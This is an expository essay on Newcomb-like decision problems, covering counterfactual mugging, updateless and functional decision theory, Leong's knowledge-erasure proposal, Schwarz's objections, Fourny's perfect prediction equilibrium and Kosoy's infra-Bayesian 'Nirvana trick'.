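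The same conflict can arise in a card game. A player draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it. The opponent, who knows the player's policy, then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and the player loses *p*² dollars. A player who shows a low card loses nothing. But if the player always shows low cards, the opponent can infer that a hidden card is high, so the player loses $1 on every high card and 50 cents on average. A player who never shows a card always loses 25 cents. This policy is better on average, but following it after drawing a low card means giving up a sure saving of 25 cents.

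One argument for paying the mugger uses a symmetric version, in which the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. Always paying earns a certain $9,900, while always refusing earns nothing. A commenter who proposed this version took it as a sign that agents who care about what would have happened are more rational.

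It supports a narrower conclusion. A player who has seen heads can reason that the same deliberation produces both her answer now and the answer she would have given on tails. If so, then if she pays now, she would also have been willing to pay on tails, and she collects the reward in the world she is in. She can see this without evaluating policies. In the original game, a player who has seen tails gains nothing from that connection.

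### Policies and logical connections

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends paying. A UDT agent chooses the policy that is best as judged before any observation, and then follows it. Soares and Fallenstein distinguish two ideas in UDT, either of which a theorist can adopt without the other: choosing among policies instead of acts, and setting the output of the agent's algorithm, as in FDT.

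In one example, a researcher has the source code of a wealthy artificial agent and a computer virus that would cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each. Once the virus is out, the agent can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. After a release, a CDT agent would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays, which gives the researcher good reason to release the virus. An agent using a version of CDT that chooses the best policy would refuse to pay, and the researcher, foreseeing this, would not release the virus. This reasoning doesn't require a logical connection, because the agent's policy helps cause the researcher's prediction.

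Suppose the researcher makes the prediction from an old copy of the agent's original code, and the agent has since had a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. Even if it chooses among policies, a causal agent assumes that its present decision cannot affect the copy. It therefore sees no point in rewriting itself, and it pays when the researcher demands money. To refuse, it has to recognise that the copy will reach the same conclusion it does.

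In the mirror token trade, the players need only recognise the logical connection, since they observe nothing that could make choosing a policy different from choosing an act. In counterfactual mugging, recognising the connection is not enough. An agent who first rules out heads finds that her answer affects only her own $100, so she refuses. In their preferred version of FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares have agents both recognise logical connections and compare policies.

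Pruning whole policies therefore combines two decisions. The first is to keep the outcomes that the observation has excluded, and the second is to match each policy with the prediction it would have produced. Someone who made only the first would give every policy the same probability of a full box, and so would take both boxes.

### When an outcome becomes impossible

Oesterheld's principle is that impossible outcomes should be irrelevant, but he does not specify when they must be impossible. A commenter on his essay objected that whether an outcome is impossible depends on what the agent knows. In counterfactual mugging, the $10,000 becomes impossible only when the agent learns how the coin landed. The commenter suggested limiting the principle to outcomes that are impossible at the time of the decision.

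With that amendment, an agent who has seen tails should ignore the $10,000 and refuse to pay. A UDT agent pays because of an outcome she knows will not happen, so she violates the amended principle. So a principle that Oesterheld used against CDT in Newcomb's problem counts against UDT in this one, unless UDT's defender treats the decision as one the agent made before the toss.

The predictor could also replace the coin with a distant binary digit of pi, counting 1 as heads and 0 as tails. If the digit is 0, the reward for paying was never possible, even before anyone calculated the digit. An agent who doesn't know the digit cannot tell which outcome is impossible, so a policy of paying still has an expected value of $4,950 for her. After learning that the digit is 0, a UDT agent would still pay, even though she could have received the reward only if arithmetic had been different. This is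 harder to accept than paying after an ordinary coin toss, because the coin could have landed heads. But the agent was equally uncertain beforehand in both cases, and UDT evaluates policies using that earlier uncertainty.

Oesterheld's commenter also noted that a CDT agent behaves roughly like an EDT or UDT agent if she thinks she might be the predictor's simulation of her. Suppose she wants the real person to have the money, and let *s* be the probability that the agent asked for $100 is a simulation run after heads. Paying then gains 10,000*s* − 100(1 − *s*) dollars in expectation, which is positive if *s* is above about 1%, so she should pay under CDT. This argument depends on the predictor running a simulation. Chris Leong points out in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* that a predictor might instead work out her choice by general reasoning, without running anything she could mistake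 for herself.

### Leong's proposal to erase knowledge

Leong prefers to keep pruning but change what the agent knows when she prunes. He starts with what he calls raw counterfactuals, which are complete and consistent alternatives to the actual situation. He constructs one by altering parts of a causal model of the situation until everything fits together, including the agent's past and anything that responded to it. He contrasts these with CDT's hypotheticals, in which an agent is the kind of person who defects until the moment of decision and then magically cooperates. That shortcut is harmless when nothing important depends on her past, but in Newcomb's problem the prediction depends on it.

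The procedure then has these steps:

1. List the raw counterfactuals that are consistent with what the agent knows.
2. If they include more than one option, choose the option with the highest payoff.
3. If only one remains, erase some of the knowledge that excluded the others, and list the raw counterfactuals again.
4. Choose the best option from the new list.

In the ordinary Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, two raw counterfactuals remain, $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so nothing needs erasing. With transparent boxes, an agent who sees the million and knows that the predictor is perfect has only one raw counterfactual, one-boxing. Leong therefore erases the agent's knowledge of what she will do, and also her knowledge that the box is full, since she could infer her choice from it. She may now either see a full box and take only that box, or see an empty one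 and take both. Leong also widens the question from what is best for the agent who sees a million to what is best for the agent at the end, whatever she sees. One-boxing then earns $999,000 more than two-boxing.

The predictor has to consider how someone who takes both boxes would respond to a full box, but with a perfect predictor no such person ever sees one. Leong addresses this by treating the full box as an input that represents a situation. An agent can respond to that input even if the situation it represents is inconsistent.

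Erasing too much also causes trouble. Leong imagines that anyone who takes one box then chooses between $1,000 and $2,000, and anyone who takes both then chooses between nothing and $10 million. If the agent forgets everything about how she decides, including that she wants as much money as possible, taking one box no longer has a definite payoff. Leong solves this by combining the three decisions into one policy. The best policy that starts with one box yields $1,002,000, and the best that starts with both yields $10,001,000, so she should take both.

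Leong requires the erasure of knowledge to leave perfectly consistent counterfactuals, and says that if no erasure does, the situation isn't a decision problem. He also wants to forget only details that do not affect the outcome. He calls his treatment mainly informal, and these conditions leave much undecided about which knowledge to erase. In counterfactual mugging, paying and refusing are both consistent with having seen tails, so the procedure stops at the second step and the agent refuses. She would pay only if somebody decided to erase the result of the toss, and consistency gives no reason to do that. By the same steps, the homeowner pays on receiving the termite letter.

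Even with transparent boxes, consistency alone does not determine what the agent should forget. She forgets that the large box is full but remembers that the small one holds $1,000, because only the large box's contents depend on a prediction of her choice. Leong thinks that a causal model of the situation and a rule about forgetting can supply this information, so that nobody has to infer logical dependence directly from the physical world. That may be right for a predictor who has studied the agent. But a causal model that includes the predictor already represents what the prediction depends on, and erasing the right knowledge requires using that part of the model.

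Leong expects dependence to vary with what people know. In his example, a predictor arranges a game by telling each player one of two truths, either that the other player will choose A or that the other will choose the same as she does. A player who hears the first treats the other's choice as fixed, while one who hears the second treats the two choices as linked. Players who hear different truths can both be right about the same game. By contrast, under FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, how the players reason determines whether their choices depend on the same function.

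### Schwarz's objection and the replies

Schwarz thinks it is plainly wrong to take only one box when both are transparent. Anyone who sees the million is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, yet an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind because of what the other box would have contained if FDT had recommended taking both. Schwarz considers that irrelevant to someone who can see what the box does contain. He has the same objection to FDT's verdict in a blackmail case where paying $1 would save the victim from ruin. An FDT agent refuses to pay because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

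Yudkowsky and Soares reply that FDT agents end up richer. Imagine 10,000 people who face a 99% accurate predictor, half of whom would take one box on seeing the large one full and half of whom would take both. All of them take both if it is empty:

| Policy on seeing a full box | Find it full | Find it empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | 4,950 people get $1,000,000 | 50 get $1,000 | $990,010 |
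| Take both | 50 people get $1,001,000 | 4,950 get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Agents who would take one box do better on average. But within each of the middle columns, those who would take both do at least as well as the others, and Schwarz prefers this comparison. He would judge a theory by its results across decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. He also claims that a CDT agent does better than an FDT agent when the large box is empty. That holds only if the predictor resembles the one in the “Fake Options” discussion, because an FDT agent who faces Drescher's predictor also takes both boxes when the large one is empty.

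In January 2019, a commenter on Schwarz's post objected that most of his cases against FDT are logically impossible when the predictor is perfect, because no CDT agent would see the million and so none could collect the extra $1,000. The commenter added that with a fallible predictor such cases can occur but are rare, and FDT still does better on average. Schwarz answered that he had meant fallible predictors throughout. He agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but denied that this is the right test. He argued that someone designing an agent could get many of the same benefits by changing what it cares about. For example, a CDT agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to submission will also deter blackmailers, though it will still take both transparent boxes.

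A LessWrong user called dxu defended FDT differently, arguing that someone who faces a blackmailer assumes she is the real person, but a thought experiment can equally describe a hypothetical version of her whose response the blackmailer is considering. If she would refuse, dxu argued, she is probably the hypothetical one. Schwarz replied in 2020 that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He thought he could see what dxu probably meant, but found no argument that it matters to rational choice. Dxu's defence explains why an FDT agent refuses, since her response to a demand affects whether she receives one, but it gives someone who is certain that the demand is real no reason to keep refusing.

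Schwarz also questions why FDT requires agents to suppose something mathematically impossible. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes, which is false but possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines making her decision with a different function. They object that the predictor modelled her actual function, so she would also have to imagine its prediction changing, which is again impossible. This is a good objection if she imagines switching functions at the last moment, but if she imagines having always been a different kind of person, the predictor would have studied that person, and its prediction would differ for ordinary causal reasons.

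But Schwarz's supposition covers less than FDT's. If the agent had always been a different kind of person, that would not have changed an opponent in another galaxy who independently came to the same decision theory. Schwarz thinks it is a weakness of FDT that it connects choices this widely, and gives the example of a man deciding whether to have children. Having them would make him miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, the man would probably not exist, so under FDT he should have them.

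The man knows that he exists, just as the person with the transparent boxes can see the million. If he considers only what kind of person he might have been, he stays childless, because his character had no influence on his father. The recommendation to have children comes from the logical connection between his decision and his father's. The January 2019 commenter replied that the story leads to a contradiction if every ancestor is certain to have reasoned the same way, and that if the match is only probable, following FDT makes a person more likely to exist. Schwarz had meant the uncertain version, and he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in it.

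## A two-step exchange between players who predict each other

The predictors in the earlier problems followed fixed rules, such as filling a box for anyone they expected to one-box. In a trade between two people, each person has their own interests and tries to predict what the other will do. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) solves such games entirely by eliminating outcomes. Its theory therefore provides a rule for which branches to remove, which the commenter under Soares's essay found missing from "CDT with pruning".

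The theory covers games without chance moves that can be represented by a finite tree. The players take turns, each knows every earlier move (perfect information), and no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. Each player must also reason as a one-boxer does, treating earlier moves as responses to an accurate forecast of her own move, and all the players must know this about one another.

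### The assurance game

In the simplest example, Peter moves first. He can stop, which ends the game, or cooperate, in which case Mary chooses between cooperating and defecting:

| | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter stops | 0 | 0 |
| Peter cooperates, Mary defects | −1 | 2 |
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 |

Baczyk and Fourny (2023), in *Nashian game theory is incompatible with quantum physics*, present this exchange as a story about a baker who decides whether to hand over a loaf and a customer who then decides whether to pay. The exchange has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with the driver in Peter's role.

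The standard method, backward induction, starts from the last move. Mary prefers 2 to 1, so she would defect. Peter prefers 0 to −1, so he stops. Both get 0, although both would prefer 1.

Fourny and colleagues ask instead which outcome the players could all foresee and still bring about. They use two principles:

- Preemption: if a player could have guaranteed herself more by leaving the path to an outcome, then that outcome is impossible, because she would have foreseen it and left the path.
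- Rational choice: if every remaining outcome of one move is better for the player than every remaining outcome of her other moves, she makes that move, and the outcomes of the other moves become impossible.

Both principles apply only at points that the game is certain to reach, so the reasoning starts at the first move and works forward. Suppose the players foresee that Peter will cooperate and Mary will defect. Peter would then stop instead, because he prefers 0 to −1, so preemption removes this outcome. Cooperating can now lead only to 1, which Peter prefers to 0, so he cooperates. Mary's only remaining move is to cooperate, and each player gets 1.

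Fourny and colleagues describe the argument that eliminates Mary's defection as a proof by contradiction. The assumption that Mary defects implies that Peter stops, which would leave her no chance to defect. This refutes the assumption without showing that Peter stops, so stopping can itself become impossible later without contradicting the argument.

Dupuy proposed this way of reasoning in 2000. He called the ordinary picture, with a fixed past and several possible futures, "occurring time". In his "projected time", everyone foresees a single course of events, which must be one that the players still carry out when they foresee it.

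### The Γ-game

Fourny and colleagues designed a larger example, the Γ-game, only to show how the procedure works. Peter first goes left or right. If he goes left, Mary chooses between two outcomes, A and B. If he goes right, Mary goes left or right, and Peter then makes the final choice.

| Outcome | How the players reach it | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Peter left, Mary chooses A | 1 | – |
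| B | Peter left, Mary chooses B | −1 | – |
| C | Peter right, Mary left, Peter chooses C | 4 | 1 |
| D | Peter right, Mary left, Peter chooses D | 0 | – |
| E | Peter right, Mary right, Peter chooses E | 2 | 3 |
| F | Peter right, Mary right, Peter chooses F | 5 | 0 |
| G | Peter right, Mary right, Peter chooses G | 3 | 2 |

The dashes mark payoffs that the procedure never uses. The eliminations go as follows:

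1. B gives Peter −1. If he foresaw it, he would go right, where he gets at least 0, so B is impossible.
2. D gives Peter 0. With B gone, going left guarantees him 1, so D is impossible.
3. Going right now gives Peter 2, 3, 4 or 5, and going left gives him 1. He goes right, which removes A.
4. F gives Mary 0. With D gone, going left guarantees her 1, so F is impossible.
5. Going right now gives Mary 2 or 3, and going left gives her 1. She goes right, which removes C.
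6. Peter chooses between E, which gives him 2, and G, which gives him 3. He chooses G.

The solution gives Peter 3 and Mary 2. At his last move, Peter passes up the 5 he would get from F, just as Mary passes up 2 in the assurance game. Backward induction leads instead to C, where Peter gets 4 and Mary gets 1. If Mary went right, Peter would take the 5 and she would get 0, so she goes left.

### What the procedure guarantees

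Fourny and colleagues prove that every game within their scope has exactly one such solution, which they call the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium. At each point, exactly one move remains. The moving player's best remaining outcome is never removed, because an outcome is removed only when another move guarantees that player more. If outcomes of two different moves remained, the worst of them would be worse for the player than everything left under the other move, so preemption would remove it.

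They also prove that the solution is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for both players. The procedure removes each other outcome because the player moving at that point could guarantee a higher payoff. The final outcome gives that player at least the guaranteed payoff, so the removed outcome can't be better for both.

A player can do worse under perfect prediction than under backward induction. In the Γ-game, Peter gets 3 instead of 4. Fourny and colleagues examine all 18 ways of ranking the outcomes in a tree shaped like the assurance game. The two methods agree in 15. Of the other three, both players do better under perfect prediction only in the assurance game itself, and Mary does worse in the remaining two.

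### Simultaneous moves and hidden information

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends the procedure to games in which the players move simultaneously. For each player, the extended procedure finds the highest payoff that some act guarantees and removes every outcome that gives the player less. It then recalculates the guarantees from the remaining outcomes and repeats the process.

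In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player can guarantee at least 1 by defecting, which rules out the two outcomes where one player gets 0. Only the matching outcomes remain, so cooperating now guarantees 2, which rules out mutual defection. Douglas Hofstadter reached the same answer in 1983 through what he called superrationality. He argued that ideal reasoners in the same position will reach the same conclusion, so they need only compare the outcomes in which they act alike.

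That argument needs a symmetric game, but Fourny's procedure does not. In this game, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player can guarantee 5 and the column player 3. Ruling out outcomes that give either player less than their guarantee leaves only (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). The guarantees then rise to 6 and 8, and only (6, 8) remains. Both players prefer it to (5, 6), the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing only their own act.

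In simultaneous games, however, the procedure may eliminate every outcome. Two drivers playing chicken get 0 each if both go straight and 2 each if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Swerving guarantees at least 1, which rules out the crash. With the crash ruled out, going straight seems to guarantee 3, but no outcome gives both drivers 3, so none remains. This problem doesn't arise for a driver who knows that the other is her copy. She gets 2 if they both swerve and 0 if they both go straight, so she swerves. Both drivers also swerve under Hofstadter's method.

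Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) further extends the approach to players who can't see some earlier moves. A player can rule out an outcome only by deviating at a decision that every surviving outcome involves, since a later elimination might otherwise show that she never faces that decision. There is again at most one solution, and it is Pareto-optimal if it exists.

### Whether the past is fixed

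A conventional game theorist will object that Peter has already cooperated by the time Mary moves and nothing she does can change that, so she should defect and take 2 instead of 1.

Fourny and colleagues agree that Mary cannot affect Peter's earlier move, but they deny that this means he would have made the same move if she had been going to defect. In their terms, his move is causally independent of hers but counterfactually dependent on it. They compare this to measurements on a pair of entangled photons, where the results depend on each other although neither causes the other.

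Newcomb's problem illustrates the distinction. A two-boxer believes that the prediction was right but could have been wrong, so she thinks she would have got nothing if she had taken one box. A one-boxer believes that the predictor would have been right either way, so she thinks she would have got only $1,000 if she had taken both. Fourny and colleagues consider both players rational. Like Wolpert and Benford, they trace the dispute to something the problem leaves unspecified, in this case what would have happened if the player had chosen differently.

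In his 2017 paper, Fourny presents this as a third theory alongside CDT and EDT. Like some versions of CDT, it evaluates options with conditionals such as "if I took one box, it would contain a million", but it does not assume that the prediction would have been the same whatever the agent chose. It therefore recommends one-boxing when the predictor is perfect. Fourny insists that the theory is not EDT, because such conditionals can hold in only one direction, while a correlation holds in both. But the 2015 paper equates counterfactual dependence with statistical dependence when choices and events are treated as random variables, and calls it symmetrical. By that definition, smoking would depend counterfactually on the lesion, and the theory would be hard to distinguish from EDT.

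The reply to the game theorist shows that Mary can consistently believe in the dependence, but not that she should. If she defects, she has done nothing impossible. According to Fourny, choosing an eliminated act would show that the player was irrational or that the assumptions did not hold. A conventional theorist will say that Mary has good reason to prove the assumptions false, since she gains 1 by defecting.

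Fourny and colleagues also criticise backward induction. Suppose a referee puts dollars on a table one at a time, and two players take turns choosing whether to take the pot and end the game or leave it. Backward induction tells the first player to take the first dollar. But this conclusion depends on what rational players would do with a large pot, and rational players would never have let one build up. If the players predict each other perfectly, they leave the money until the last turn, and the reasoning involves only decisions they actually reach.

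Game theorists disagree about how serious this problem is. Robert Aumann argued that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction, and Stalnaker denied this. Fourny and colleagues cite Joseph Halpern's finding that the two interpreted "if the player were to reach this point" differently. The dispute about Mary's move is also about how to interpret a conditional.

### Where the logical connection enters

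The assurance game shows which step of the elimination needs the connection. Let D mean that Peter cooperates and Mary defects, S that Peter stops, and C that both cooperate. In outline, the argument in the 2015 paper is:

- If D, then S, because Peter would have foreseen the defection.
- If D, then not S, because Mary moves only if Peter has not stopped.
- Therefore not D.
- If not D, then C, because Peter prefers 1 to 0.

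A conventional game theorist can accept the first three lines. Under backward induction, too, a rational Peter who predicts correctly never ends up with −1. The disagreement is over the last line, because Peter stopping would also make D false. To infer that cooperating would bring him 1, Peter must assume that his forecast would still have been right if he had cooperated. Fourny makes a similar distinction in the prisoner's dilemma. The first round of eliminations requires only that the players are rational and predict correctly in the actual world, while the later rounds require this in every possible world.

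Without that assumption, Peter would be reasoning much like Drescher's pedestrian, who decided that crossing was safe because no car would hit her. Peter's inference is better than hers only if Mary, unlike the traffic, bases her choice on what he would have foreseen. If Mary uses backward induction instead, the same deletion leaves Peter with a payoff of −1.

The assumption about prediction therefore amounts to a logical connection, at least when the players predict each other by reasoning. Fourny makes the same point about superrational players, whose decisions match because they apply the same logic to the same assumptions. But he and his colleagues assume the connection from the start, so the procedure works out its consequences and cannot be used to determine whether a real baker's forecast depends on what the customer will do.

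Even when pruning and FDT start from the same connection, they can lead to different choices. One of the two games in which Mary does worse under perfect prediction could describe a request for money:

| | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter does not ask | 1 | 2 |
| Peter asks, Mary refuses | 0 | 1 |
| Peter asks, Mary pays | 2 | 0 |

Preemption removes the outcome in which Peter asks and Mary refuses, because Peter would have foreseen the refusal and not asked. Asking now leads only to a payoff of 2 for Peter, so he asks, and Mary pays and gets 0, her worst result. Under CDT, she refuses when asked, since 1 is better than 0. An FDT agent also refuses, but her reason is that if her decision function outputs a refusal, Peter foresees it and does not ask, so she gets 2.

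Fourny and colleagues can agree with a defender of FDT that Peter would have foreseen a refusal. Under the elimination procedure, this makes it impossible for someone Peter has asked to refuse, whereas for an FDT agent it is the best reason to refuse. Someone who compared whole policies, as in the transparent-box problem, would also refuse.

Peter faces a similar choice at the end of the Γ-game. If his decision function would choose F, Mary foresees this and goes left, so he gets 4. If it would choose G, as the published solution requires, she goes right and he gets 3. Under FDT he would therefore choose F if she went right.

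### When a forecast can be wrong

Suppose Peter correctly predicts Mary's move in the assurance game with probability *r*, whichever move she would make, and cooperates only if he expects her to. A policy of cooperating is worth *r* to Mary, and a policy of defecting is worth 2(1 − *r*), so cooperating is better if *r* is above two thirds. At 90% accuracy, cooperating is worth 0.9 and defecting is worth 0.2.

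The argument for preemption fails if predictions are less than 100% accurate. Peter may then wrongly expect Mary to cooperate, so he can cooperate and she can defect without contradiction. If that outcome stays in the tree, cooperating can bring Peter either −1 or 1, while stopping brings him 0. Because 0 lies between those two payoffs, the principle of rational choice doesn't apply and the procedure gives no answer.

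The theory uses only the order of the payoffs, so adding probabilities would change it considerably. If Mary's payoff for defecting were 1,000 instead of 2, the eliminations would be the same, but a policy of cooperating would be worthwhile for her only if Peter's forecast were more than 99.9% accurate. Peter's choice also depends on probabilities, because cooperating has a positive expected payoff for him only if he thinks Mary is more than 50% likely to cooperate.

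Fourny and colleagues point out that prediction does not have to be perfect, as long as the players believe it is. Two players who believe this will both cooperate, and the result will confirm their predictions. This may describe how some honest people behave, but it gives Mary no reason to keep the belief if she learns that Peter is only guessing. Fourny and colleagues also suggest that players who reject the reasoning could use the procedure to choose an outcome and then sign a contract to carry it out. An enforceable contract would give Mary an ordinary causal reason to cooperate.

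Halpern and Rafael Pass use a more cautious kind of pruning. As Fourny describes it, they assume that a player's choice may influence what others expect, but not that others always foresee the choice correctly. Their rule removes an act only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of another act. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting yields between 1 and 3 and cooperating yields between 0 and 2, so the rule removes neither.

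## A learner that treats wrong predictions as infinitely good

Fourny's players rule out an outcome because one of them would have foreseen and avoided it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel get a similar effect without deleting any outcomes. In their theory, infra-Bayesianism, an agent can imagine that it receives an infinite reward whenever a prediction about it is wrong. The agent plans for the worst case, and an infinite reward is never the worst case, so outcomes where the prediction is wrong don't affect its choice.

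### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy and Appel published the theory in 2020 to solve a problem about learning. An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete probability distribution over what might happen, and shifts probability towards the ones that predict well. This works reliably if one of the hypotheses is true, but the world is usually more complicated than anything a learner can store. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argues that Newcomb-like problems are a special case of this difficulty, because an agent can't hold an exact model of a predictor that is modelling the agent.

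An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can therefore be incomplete. A learner can believe that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0 while having no opinion about the odd-numbered bits, not even that each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Formally, its hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions on which the even-numbered bits are 0. To evaluate a policy, the agent works out the expected payoff under each member of the set and keeps the lowest. It then picks the policy whose lowest figure is highest. If *e* stands for a possible environment, meaning an account of how the world responds to the agent, the rule is to choose the policy that maximises:

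min over *e* of E(payoff | policy, *e*)

The agent is less pessimistic than this sounds, because it assumes the worst only within each hypothesis and gives the hypotheses themselves ordinary probabilities. A hypothesis in which a meteor kills the agent whatever it does lowers every policy's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses.

### The infinite reward

In Newcomb's problem, the agent has no probability for what the predictor did. Worst-case planning alone then leads it to two-box, because one-boxing might yield nothing and two-boxing yields at least $1,000. Kosoy and Appel change this with what they call the Nirvana trick. The agent supposes that if its act contradicts the prediction, it enters a state of infinite reward:

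| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxes | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent one-boxes. Its belief about infinite rewards is bizarre, but Kosoy points out that no observation will ever contradict it, because a perfect predictor is never wrong.

A reader asked whether it would work as well to assign minus infinity to wrong predictions and have the agent plan for the best case. One-boxing then scores max(1,000,000, −∞) = 1,000,000 and two-boxing scores max(−∞, 1,000) = 1,000. Kosoy agreed that this agent makes the same choice. Minus infinity has to be paired with best-case planning, because an agent that combined it with worst-case planning would score both acts at minus infinity and have no reason to prefer either. Kosoy favours the worst-case version because it guarantees the agent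 at least a hypothesis's worst-case payoff if the true environment fits that hypothesis.

In both versions the infinite entries never contribute to a score, so the result is the same as deleting the two cells. The method differs from pruning only in the next step. In the game between copies, the dependence between the moves came from rescaling each row after the deletion. Worst-case planning uses no probabilities for the prediction, so there is nothing to rescale. Instead, the agent looks for the worst environment separately for each policy, so the prediction it plans around can change with the policy, whereas CDT would hold the prediction fixed.

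The trick also works for a fallible predictor, which simple deletion could not handle. In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, AdamShimi (2021) describes the general method, which takes an environment that responds to the agent's policy and makes a separate copy for each policy, with that policy written in as the predictor's forecast. The agent gets the infinite reward if it ever acts differently from the policy written into its environment. Suppose the predictor always forecasts correctly but fills or empties the box wrongly 1% of the time. One-boxing then scores min(990,000, ∞) = 990,000, and two-boxing scores min(∞, 11,000) = 11,000.

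The recipe excludes only pairs of a policy and a forecast of a different policy, so it still allows every combination of act and box contents. But whoever applies it must know that the errors come from filling the boxes and not from the forecast. An FDT agent needs the same information to include a random factor in its graph.

### Leong's objection and the zero-weight version

Chris Leong, who would rather keep pruning and erase some of the agent's knowledge, asked Kosoy in an online discussion why someone should assign infinite rewards by hand, only for the agent to ignore them, instead of just crossing those cases out. He thought the trick only returns what its user put in, and that using infinity creates a false sense of having solved something. He would have found it more convincing if the infinite reward had arisen naturally from the theory.

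Kosoy answered that the infinite reward isn't needed. She had already described a replacement on AXRP, in which the agent can represent an impossible event by an empty set of distributions, and the minimum over an empty set is infinity by convention. A more recent version is in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, part of Brittany Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. Gelb lets the probabilities of what happens next add up to less than 1, and interprets the missing weight as the probability of a logical contradiction. If an act departs from the forecast policy, all outcomes that could follow have a total weight of zero. Gelb uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so the worst case is the highest expected loss, and a branch with no weight adds nothing to it. The worst case is max(0, 0) = 0 for one-boxing and max(0, 1) = 1 for two-boxing.

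This is still crossing out, in better notation. What it adds is a rule for crossing out that is the same in every problem, so nobody can adjust it to get a preferred verdict. It therefore matters that the rule succeeds on the termite letter, where ordinary pruning led the homeowner to pay. Gelb gives termites a probability of 1% and sets the loss at 1 for termites and 0.001 for paying. Each policy has to face both possible forecasts:

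| | Forecast: she would pay | Forecast: she would refuse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 | 0.01099 |
| Would refuse | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the top right cell, the predictor writes only if there are termites. The agent would then pay, contrary to the prediction, so the 1% of the weight on termites disappears. In the bottom left cell, the agent contradicts the prediction in the 99% of cases where a letter arrives, so only the case with termites and no letter remains. Refusing has the better worst case, a loss of $10,000 compared with $10,990 for paying. These are the same figures an FDT agent calculates.

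Gelb's rule deletes only combinations of a policy with a forecast of another policy, whereas ordinary pruning can delete combinations of an act with the state of the house. Gelb's rule also keeps the cases in which no letter arrives. An agent following the rule also pays in counterfactual mugging. In a later episode, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy described the behaviour as "more or less equivalent to so-called functional decision theory".

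Leong's complaint still partly holds, because somebody must specify what would happen under every policy before the agent can cross anything out. In Gelb's model, a different policy would change who receives a letter but not whether the house has termites. Someone who mistakenly wrote that termites depend on the owner's policy could apply the same rule and conclude that she should pay.

### What a learner can find out

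Kosoy regarded all this as a side issue. Her main reply was that CDT and EDT are too simple to be worth comparing, because both assume the agent already knows how the world works. She preferred to ask what an agent learns to do when it faces the same problem many times. The usual theory of such learning is reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives.

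Newcomb's original problem doesn't show the difference, since Kosoy concedes that an ordinary reinforcement learner will succeed there. If every prediction is right, it learns to one-box because one-boxing has earned more. Counterfactual mugging is harder for a learner that judges each act by the reward that follows it. After tails, paying always loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so it learns to refuse. The predictor then never rewards it after heads, and it averages nothing per round, although a policy of paying would average $4,950. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that James Bell and co-workers proved in 2021 that learners of a common type can settle only on policies they would still choose after adopting them, and may therefore never reach the best one.

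An infra-Bayesian learner's average reward provably approaches that of the best policy in repeated problems that meet a condition called pseudocausality, assuming a suitable hypothesis is on the learner's list from the start. Kosoy stresses that this result describes a standard for algorithms to meet, not an algorithm. A learner could meet the standard by blindly trying out whole policies, but she thinks the point is to exploit regularities in the world.

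This answers Leong in part. Someone still has to include the hypothesis that mismatches are impossible, but experience can then count against it. Suppose a smoking lesion problem is repeated, and chance decides in each round whether the agent has the lesion, regardless of what the agent does. A learner that begins by suspecting that smoking without the lesion is impossible must give up that hypothesis once it smokes in a round without the lesion. With a perfect predictor, a mismatch never occurs. A learner that can vary its behaviour may therefore be able to tell a predictor from a lesion, which nobody could do from the pruned table.

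A causal decision theorist can reply that repetition changes the problem. If the predictor learns from earlier rounds, one-boxing today causes it to fill the box tomorrow, and CDT can recommend one-boxing for that reason. In that case, a learner's success over many rounds does not settle what someone should do if they meet the predictor only once.

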